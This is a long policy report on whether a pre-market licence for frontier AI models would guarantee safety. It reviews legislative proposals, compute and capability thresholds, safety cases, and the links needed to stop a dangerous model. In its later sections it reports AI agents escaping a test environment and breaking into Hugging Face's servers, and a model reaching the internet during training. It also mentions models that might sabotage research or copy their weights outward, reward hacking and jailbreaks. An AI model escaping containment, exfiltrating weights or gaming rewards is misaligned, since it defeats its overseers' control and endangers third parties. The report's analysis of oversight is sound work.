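# Does a pre-market licence for AI models guarantee safety or only reassure?

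## What is a pre-market licence, and who proposes one for AI?

A pre-market licence for artificial intelligence (AI) is permission from a public authority that a developer would need before legally releasing a powerful AI model. Governments already require similar licences for new drugs and aircraft designs, and since 2023 legislators, researchers and some AI executives have suggested one for AI. Critics reply that such a licence would reassure the public without guaranteeing safety, because officials could approve a dangerous model that then causes harm.

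Judging that charge requires some knowledge of how companies build and release these models. It also requires a fairly strict definition of a licence, because several of the best-known proposals are much weaker than a licence.

### How a model reaches its users

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and computer code, has it repeatedly guess the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly in response to the guesses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that this simple process produces surprisingly broad abilities, and that dangerous ones can appear without anyone having predicted them. The paper is concerned with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time.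 Lawmakers usually identify these models by whether the computing used to train them exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations.

After the main training run, the developer trains the model further so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. Testers then run capability evaluations, in which they might check whether the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network by itself. Because the underlying ability usually stays in the weights even when the model has learned to refuse, developers add other safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past those safeguards. An examiner therefore has to establish both what the model can do and how well the developer keeps users from its most dangerous capabilities.

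Most companies release a model through a chatbot or a programming interface. The weights stay on the company's computers, so the company can later tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy of such an open-weight model can run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. In either case, the developer's staff have often been using the model for some time before its public release, a practice known as internal deployment.

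Companies also keep developing their models after release. They train them further, connect them to new tools and open new functions to customers, so a model can be a rather different product six months later, whereas a drug stays the same molecule after approval. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, counts a new fine-tuning option (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples), a release of weights or an added feature as a "substantial modification" if the change makes a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk necessary.

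### What separates a licence from its neighbours

Most advocates of a pre-market licence for AI have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind as a model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024), two Harvard researchers who study the FDA, define approval regulation. Under their definition, the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

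The link between the firm's tests and the regulator's decision matters more than either alone. Since the firm needs its results accepted, the regulator can dictate how it runs the tests. The regulator's standard is also likely to be higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. And a company whose profits depend on its next product has good reason to behave well toward the regulator that will judge it. On this account, most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether the system works well for drugs, but they think a simple copy would suit frontier AI badly, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product and partly because there is no settled list of harms to look for.

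Several weaker arrangements resemble approval regulation from a distance:

- Registration tells the authority who is building what.
- A transparency duty makes the developer publish or report its test results, and leaves it free to release the model whatever those results are. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, worked in this way.
- Voluntary testing gives government examiners a look at the model for as long as the developer is willing.
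- A blocking power lets the government stop a model that the developer could otherwise release without asking anyone.

The last of these, a blocking power, is the easiest to confuse with a licence, because both can end with an official forbidding a release. They differ in what happens if the authority does nothing, whether because it is short of staff or because its experts can't agree. The developer can't release the model without a licence, but can release it if the government doesn't use a blocking power. An applicant for a licence also has to show that the model is safe enough, whereas a government with a blocking power has to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier models, the side with the burden of proof will tend to lose.

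Licences also differ in the step they control. Anderljung and colleagues raise the possibility of "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI", as one option among several for enforcing safety standards. A deployment licence comes when there is a finished model to test, but by then the weights exist, so a thief can steal them and the developer's staff can use them. A development licence would come before training, when there are no weights to steal or use. The examiner would also have no model to test, so the decision would have to rest on the developer's security, its plans and the capabilities of its previous model. American drug law controls both steps, requiring one clearance before a company studies a new compound in patients and another before it sells the drug.

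### From licences to blocking powers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. Altman did not discuss the burden of proof, but a licence by its nature puts it on the applicant. Carpenter and Ezell recall that at a congressional hearing that year, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like regime that would weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. Later in 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework built around licensing.

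Two years later, the same two senators proposed a different scheme. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require every developer of an "advanced" AI system to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers could not deploy such a system without complying. The scheme resembles a licence in that testing is compulsory, but the bill gives the department no stated power to refuse release based on test results. A developer would have to prove only that it took part, not that its system is safe. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, this is the first half of approval regulation without the second. The second half might follow, because the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing.

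Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal so far, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Its duties increase with the size of the company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks before or at release. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an outside assessor, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the models' expected benefits to outweigh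 their catastrophic risk.

The bill requires assessors, rather than developers, to hold a licence. Once a developer has published its report, it may release its model without waiting for anyone. An assessor that concludes the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may then suspend or restrict the model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from control.

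This power reaches further than a deployment licence because the Secretary could also halt training or internal use, and an order would normally cover altered versions of the model. It is otherwise weaker. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. The forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the government would see a lot under this bill but could act only on large events, which seems a fair reading.

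Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has moved between the two ideas. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that AI regulation should follow the pattern of the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing of frontier models and release "blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards. Taken literally, the analogy implies a licence, since an aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator before its design carries passengers. The policy framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is more cautious. In it, the company asks for a government able to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but also warns against heavy-handed power.

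The draft bill that Anthropic's representatives took to Capitol Hill in October is narrower still. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that independent evaluators would periodically assess the company and its models, and would report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The harm thresholds are close to those of the FRONTIER Act, but a federal judge would decide whether to shut down a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, neither the Commerce Department nor any other federal agency could do so on its own authority. The government would have to make its case in court while the model stayed in use, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the order can come before the hearing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank,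 called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but also "weaker" than the House bill.

At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation that go beyond his company's draft. Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), summarised all five:

- Developers would assess risks before they start to train a new frontier model or use it in-house, as well as before release.
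- Government bodies or accredited third parties would test and audit the models, and the authorities could stop release, training or internal use where the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- A much more capable model would have to wait some 60 to 90 days before its developer used it to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
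- Authorities could halt the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The last principle comes closest to approval regulation, since it gives the authority a standard to hold a model against. But in Mynavi News' summary, the authorities step in to stop a model, and developers don't have to wait for approval. The summary also doesn't specify who would have to prove that a model meets or fails the standard. Legislators could write either a licence or a blocking power from the same five sentences. Their choice would decide whether an official has to approve a model before its public release, which is most of what this report's opening charge is about.

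Other 2026 proposals do not involve licensing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists an AI Kill Switch Act, under which companies would have to maintain the means to shut their systems down, and a planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban "superintelligence" outright rather than license it.

None of these proposals is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote possible. On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) still described American AI legislation as largely stalled, with Democrats due to take control of both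 chambers in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has a voluntary scheme at federal level. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify because of its capabilities in biology. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

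A rejected draft from May set that window at up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The administration had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The leading AI companies discussed it at the White House the next day. Smaller ones were unhappy to be left out, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

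A second voluntary measure followed on 29 September, when the President and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on model controls and audits, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. None of these commitments requires a company to get the government's consent before releasing a model. Even without a licensing law, however, the government forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

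The European Union's rules are binding, but they do not require a licence either. Under the AI Act of 2024, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to belong to a stricter class. Their providers must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they need no approval before release. The Commission can later require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the Act combines a set of duties with a blocking power. The Act does require advance checks for AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, though for many of those uses the provider carries out the check itself. Carpenter and Ezell cite these checks as an example of a barrier to entry that is not approval regulation. In November 2025 the Commission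 proposed postponing the high-risk rules and did not propose an approval step for general-purpose models.

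## What would a licence have to do to count as a guarantee?

Suppose a legislature did pass a true licence, with the burden of proof on the developer. An authority that then certified a model as safe could be claiming any of four things:

- The harm in question cannot happen.
- The harm will happen no more often than a stated rate, such as once in a thousand years.
- The evidence supports a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers call such an argument a safety case.
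- The developer followed the required procedure.

A meaningful guarantee is a justified claim that the harm can't happen or will stay below a stated rate. A safety case can support a guarantee if its conclusion is a rate. Completing a procedure isn't enough on its own, because a developer could run every required test and find that its model is dangerous.

### How a procedure can pass for a promise

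Here is an invented approval notice for an invented model:

> The Office of Model Licensing has certified Larkspur 3 as safe for general release. The developer completed every assessment in Schedule 2 and submitted the results on time. The Office has no outstanding objections.

A reader who stops after the notice's first sentence will probably conclude that Larkspur 3 can't help anyone build a weapon. The facts are in the other two sentences, which cover only paperwork. A statute can define "safe" as having met Schedule 2, so the notice could be accurate even if Schedule 2 contained no biology test, or if Larkspur 3 did badly on one and the law set no pass mark.

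Other wordings would commit the Office to more. It could say that the chance of Larkspur 3 contributing to an incident with more than 50 deaths is below one in a thousand per year, a number somebody would then have to defend. Or it could accept the developer's argument that the model adds little to what a trained biologist can already do, provided that the weights stay secure and the developer keeps monitoring accounts. This second wording is less comforting than "safe", but readers can see what would have to go wrong.

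### Which claims an examiner could support

Regulators of complex technology can rarely certify that harm is impossible. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, however small. They see a similar problem in AI models, whose training data is too vast for developers to remove everything relevant to weapons.

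A stated rate of harm is realistic for some products. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage from drugs. Doctors know what it looks like, trials can be large enough to count cases, and statisticians have standard ways of estimating its probability. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the same is true of frontier AI. They cite the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. The uncertainty about AI may be greater still, since AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined yet. An authority could still print a rate on an AI licence, but for rare catastrophes it would rest largely on judgement.

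A safety case makes that judgement explicit. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. The developer lists the hazards, removes those it can, makes the rest less likely or less severe, and records what remains. Whoever is responsible for the remaining risk then has to decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier model as a tree. The top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events, one in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction and one in which it only appears to share its developer's aims. Under each event are the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each, so an examiner can challenge any branch.

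British safety regulation often requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a developer can stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As Feakins and colleagues note, ordinary risk arithmetic breaks down if a model might cause human extinction, because the severity looks infinite and even a negligible probability then seems too high. The "reasonably practicable" test avoids this problem because it depends on whether the developer could sensibly do more. But unless the regulator also sets an upper limit on risk, a model could pass with a large remaining risk because nobody knows how to reduce it.

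Feakins and colleagues also criticise the AI safety cases proposed so far. Most of these start from a finished model, so the argument tends to be that the developer found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step. They also warn of "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. A safety case produced this way would again only record that a procedure was followed.

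### What the advocates promise

Advocates of licensing mostly promise a judgement, informed by tests, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Amodei wrote in November that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the line in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disagrees with him about how much risk would remain and considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice woefully inadequate.

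Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something closer to a true licence in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He would set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes that authority as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say what rate of harm a pass would rule out. He also expects developers to work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release, so he evidently doesn't think a pass would guarantee safety.

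Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme based on the certification of aircraft designs. A developer would need authorisation before training a model. During training, the regulator would write a list of specific requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to test whether the model met each one. The regulator would approve the model if the results satisfied the list. But *Certified Safe* counts both a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments among the major challenges still to overcome, and a certificate could be no more reliable than the list and experiments behind it.

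Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines judgements about risk with procedural checks. Developers would certify each year that they had complied with their own safety frameworks, while independent evaluators would assess the level of risk. In one version, a government agency could act on any of four violations. Three are missing documents, an unsuitable evaluator, and too little time or access for a proper evaluation. Only the fourth, a finding of significant catastrophic risk, concerns the danger itself. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Anthropic also proposes that compliance with a federal regime alone should not protect a developer from liability under state law, which suggests that compliance would not prove a model was safe.

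Even the FDA, the usual model for an AI licence, is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before it approves medical devices that use generative AI, and to rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). These advocates don't claim that a licence can make harm impossible, so instead of objecting that it can't, critics would do better to ask whether the authority would really judge the risk or only check the paperwork.

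### Five links between a rule and a stopped model

A sound certificate would also cover only the model it was issued for, so dangerous models that no examiner stopped could still harm the public. Five things have to go right in turn for a licence to stop a dangerous model. The table follows 100 imaginary dangerous models through these five steps.

| Link | What has to be true | Invented value | Models left, out of 100 |
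|---|---|---|---|
| c | The rule covers the model | 0.7 | 70 |
| s | The developer submits it | 0.9 | 63 |
| p | The danger is already present at the examination | 0.8 | 50 |
| d | The examiners find the danger | 0.8 | 40 |
| h | The refusal holds | 0.9 | 36 |

The share of dangerous models stopped is c × s × p × d × h. The values used here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. None of them looks alarming alone, but multiplied together they mean that the licensing regime stops only about 36% of dangerous models. The other 64% are missed releases, meaning dangerous models that reach users, thieves or the developer's own staff even though the regime is in force.

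Perfect testing (d = 1) would raise the share stopped to only about 45%, because examiners can't find a danger in a model they never see or one that becomes dangerous later. Full coverage (c = 1) would raise it to about 52%. Improving the weakest link generally helps most. To stop 90 of the 100 models with five equally strong links, each link would have to work about 98% of the time.

Each value applies only to the models that got through the earlier links, so the figure for d is the examiners' success rate with dangerous models that developers submitted. A developer with something to hide may be the least likely to submit, so examiners could have an excellent record with the models they see and still miss the worst ones. Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A tougher examination might catch more dangerous models, but it would give developers more reason to stay just below a compute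 threshold or to add a risky feature after approval.

The calculation also counts models rather than harm. A regime that stopped 36% of dangerous models might prevent much more than 36% of the damage if the models it missed were mostly the less capable ones, or very little if it missed the most dangerous one.

### How each link fails

Carpenter and Ezell illustrate the problem of incomplete information with a figure of five regulators. One of them sees the laboratory and all of its tests. The other four each lack something:

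- One regulator never sees the laboratory or its models, so the developer has submitted nothing (s).
- Another decides on the original model but doesn't see a later, modified version. The danger may have arrived with the modification (p).
- A third sees the laboratory but only some of its tests, and the missing results may be the worrying ones (d).
- The last sees every test, but the tests themselves miss some undesirable behaviour (d).

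The two failures of testing need different remedies. A duty to disclose all results would help a regulator who sees only some of them, though Carpenter and Ezell note that even in medicine many pivotal trials go unreported. No disclosure rule would fix poor tests, which they compare to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

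The figure leaves out coverage and the force of a refusal, but the paper discusses both elsewhere. On coverage (c), it reports criticism that existing legal definitions of risky models include some systems needlessly and omit others that matter. Companies further down the supply chain can also alter a model or build it into a larger system, and it isn't obvious when the result counts as a new product that needs its own approval.

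*Certified Safe* compares AI models with drugs to show why refusing a licence may not be effective (h). A drug that never reaches the market sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it for another use. A refused AI model still exists as a file that somebody can steal, and a rival may be able to develop something similar. The developer might also keep using the model internally without permission.

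Some proposals include no power to refuse deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's framework, and observes that the plan's evaluator could not block deployment. Even if the examiners under such a plan did excellent work, stopping an unsafe model would still depend on the developer's choice or on some other law.

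### What the chain leaves out

The 100 models in the example all exist, but a licence could also deter developers from building models they expect to be refused. If a company drops a dangerous project for that reason, the licence has prevented harm without any examination, and the 36% understates its value. But a company may also drop a useful and harmless project, and officials won't count that loss to the public. Amodei accepts in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulation can discourage innovation and that regulators often lack the information to make the right decision.

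Examiners will also refuse some safe models. Suppose developers submit 105 models, of which five are dangerous. The examiners refuse four of the five dangerous models, but also ten of the 100 safe ones. Ten of the 14 refused models would then be safe, even though the examiners judged about nine in ten models correctly. These numbers are invented as well, but the same thing will happen wherever dangerous models are rare and the tests are imperfect.

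Approving a dangerous model is a more visible mistake than refusing a safe one. When an approved model causes a disaster, investigators can trace the approval and name the officials who signed it. A wrongful refusal leaves much less evidence, because the model never goes into use, where it could have proved safe.

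## Which dangerous models would never be examined?

If a licence were required only for release, many dangerous models would never be examined. A model might use too little computing to meet the legal definition of a powerful model. It might cause harm inside the company that developed it, before anyone applied to release it. It might come from a country outside the licensing authority's jurisdiction, or from a developer who ignores the rule. A wider rule would help in some of these cases, but usually with drawbacks.

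### Models below the compute line

A licensing law has to specify which models need permission, preferably before developers spend heavily on training them. American legislators have mostly relied on a compute threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets it at 10^26 operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act uses the same number (the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), and so does the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. Illinois has a framework similar to California's (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). None of these measures requires a licence, but a licensing bill would probably use the same threshold, since companies already have to track it.

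The number made sense for years because developers trained each major model with far more computing than the last, and the results improved so regularly that researchers spoke of scaling laws. OpenAI broke the pattern in 2025 with GPT-5, which would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining (the main run, in which a model learns to predict text) to stay on trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still much better, scoring 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

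Anthropic then provided stronger evidence against the compute threshold. On 4 December 2026 it disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less computing than the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, warned that a law with only a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. He added that this threshold had already left one serious incident outside regulation, the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

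"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule might therefore cover the model people fear most at any given time, but it would miss the tier just below, which would have been the frontier a year or so earlier. It may eventually miss the top tier too, since Kaplan thinks a developer could in future remain at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 operations, as 凤凰网 reports.

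Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to build today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A developer could then build something just as dangerous with a thirty-sixth of the computing, and the law would not require it to apply for a licence.

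Legislators can lower the threshold, but that only delays the problem. At sixfold a year, a tenfold cut delays it by log 10 / log 6 years, or about 15 months. If the rate were only threefold, the same cut would delay it by about 25 months. A statute could instead lower the threshold automatically by a factor of six each year. After five years the threshold would be near 10^22 operations, and the authority would be handling applications from very many developers of harmless models.

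The argument over cost has already started. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which is where the European Union's stricter duties begin. The draft bill it circulated in October uses the same threshold, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would eventually cover startups far from the frontier. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, and expects the compliance costs to favour the richest laboratories.

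Sacks made that comparison four days before Anthropic's disclosure, which weakened it by showing that a threshold anywhere near 10^27 would have missed models that advanced the frontier. His argument about startups is stronger. McCandlish replies that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. That may be true this year, but if everyone else learns the same methods, startups will be training models as capable as today's Claude with a few times 10^24 operations, and a 10^25 threshold will miss those too.

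### Other places to draw the line

Compute is only a stand-in for capability, so the obvious alternative is to measure capability. California legislators tried a version of this in early drafts of a bill, SB 1047. The drafts covered models above 10^26 operations and any model that was equally good despite using less compute. Astral Codex Ten recounts that critics found the second clause too vague because it relied on benchmarks without specifying which ones. Legislators dropped the clause before the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it in 2024.

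A law could use Epoch's index to decide which models need a licence, but the index would make an awkward legal threshold. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, taking each model's best result on each test. Suppose a law at the end of 2025 had required a licence for every model scoring 150 or more. GPT-5.1, at 150.25, would have needed one, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.93, would not, even though Epoch's margin of error for the Claude model ran from about 147 to 153. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index. OpenAI's o3, for example, has 146.76 in one table and 147.06 in a later one. Epoch also drops any model with fewer than four benchmark results, and an unreleased model could easily have too few unless the law made its developer run the tests.

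Statisticians could deal with most of that by freezing a version of the index and adding a margin, but they would have more trouble keeping the tests hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities a model needs for AI research are getting harder to measure. A capability threshold also can't be applied until the model exists, because the developer can't know its score before then. And a general score is a poor guide to particular dangers, since a model could be mediocre overall and unusually good at virology.

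In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories hold themselves to common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He had in mind voluntary limits on the pace of development, but a licensing law could use the same number. Pretraining loss sums up a model's broad ability in one figure, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

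Kaplan (2026) answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it does not reflect that later stage. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table gives their pretraining loss and their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, as 凤凰网 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
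|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that required permission for models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's in-house index. Epoch's public figures also rank o3 higher, at about 147 compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, and the margins of error don't overlap. Anthropic's older models show a similar pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

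Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it winds down the main training run, or add a second training objective, and end up with a worse loss but an equally good product. Customers don't choose a model by its loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. To make a capability score look worse, a company would have to degrade its product or lie to the examiner. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to get high scores by illegitimate means. That last argument suits a company whose rival proposed the limit, but this doesn't affect the numbers in the table.

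A third substitute is the size of the developer. The heavier tiers of the FRONTIER Act depend on revenue and AI spending. SB 53 also has a revenue test, at $500 million a year, but applies it only to companies that have already trained a model above 10^26 operations, so a rich company with efficient models could escape altogether. The great merit of size is that an accountant can measure it. It also fits Kaplan's own view that computing remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A laboratory may need little computing for the final training run but a great deal for the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning around it, and its annual bill will show that.

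The most workable rule would probably use both company size and capability. Companies whose total spending on AI passed a threshold would have to report their models, and a fairly quick capability test would identify which of those models needed a full examination. This rule would have covered the Claude models that fall below 10^26. But large developers would have to screen many models that turn out to be harmless, and a dangerous model from a small company would still go unexamined.

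### Models in use, or stolen, before release

However well the law defines which models need a licence, a licence required only at release comes rather late. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, made this argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it while it is still on its developer's computers. A thief could steal the weights, or employees could secretly misuse the model. Even during training, the model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside machines.

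METR considers testing before release probably necessary, since it can prevent a good deal of misuse by customers, but not sufficient. It also observes that the danger of theft is harder to undo than the others. A company can end internal use of a model in an afternoon, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist, even if the company never trains or runs the model again.

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested this argument. One, the Hugging Face breach in July, happened during one of OpenAI's own capability evaluations, for which it had deliberately switched off safety systems. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* describes how the agents, which included an unreleased model, used a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software to escape their test environment. They then operated inside Hugging Face's systems for three days. A licence required at release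 would have come too late for the unreleased model. Licensing might even have made such an accident more likely, because it would require more evaluations of this kind, and evaluators often need the safeguards off to see what a model can do.

The second incident began on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI had meant to keep it offline, but the network filters failed. The company paused the training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). OpenAI was not about to release the model, so a licensing authority would have had no application to refuse. A rule requiring developers to isolate models in training might not have prevented the lapse, since OpenAI already intended to do that. The rule could have forced the company to stop, but OpenAI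 did so voluntarily. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and a company in a tighter race might not have paused.

Outsiders can also reach a model that its developer is deliberately holding back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could reportedly find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected organisations that run critical infrastructure. Within weeks, unauthorised users were reported to have got into it, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. Nobody has suggested that they took the weights, but the case shows that any licensing law would have to say whether giving a few dozen partners access counts as release. If it doesn't, outsiders can use the most dangerous model of the year for months without a licence. Anthropic held Mythos back from February until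 June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Heavy internal use makes all this more pressing. Anthropic says that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and contributed to more than 90% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on the company's internal platform. Automatic monitors checked over a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Most of those were presumably minor, and Anthropic says that individual agents rarely misbehave.

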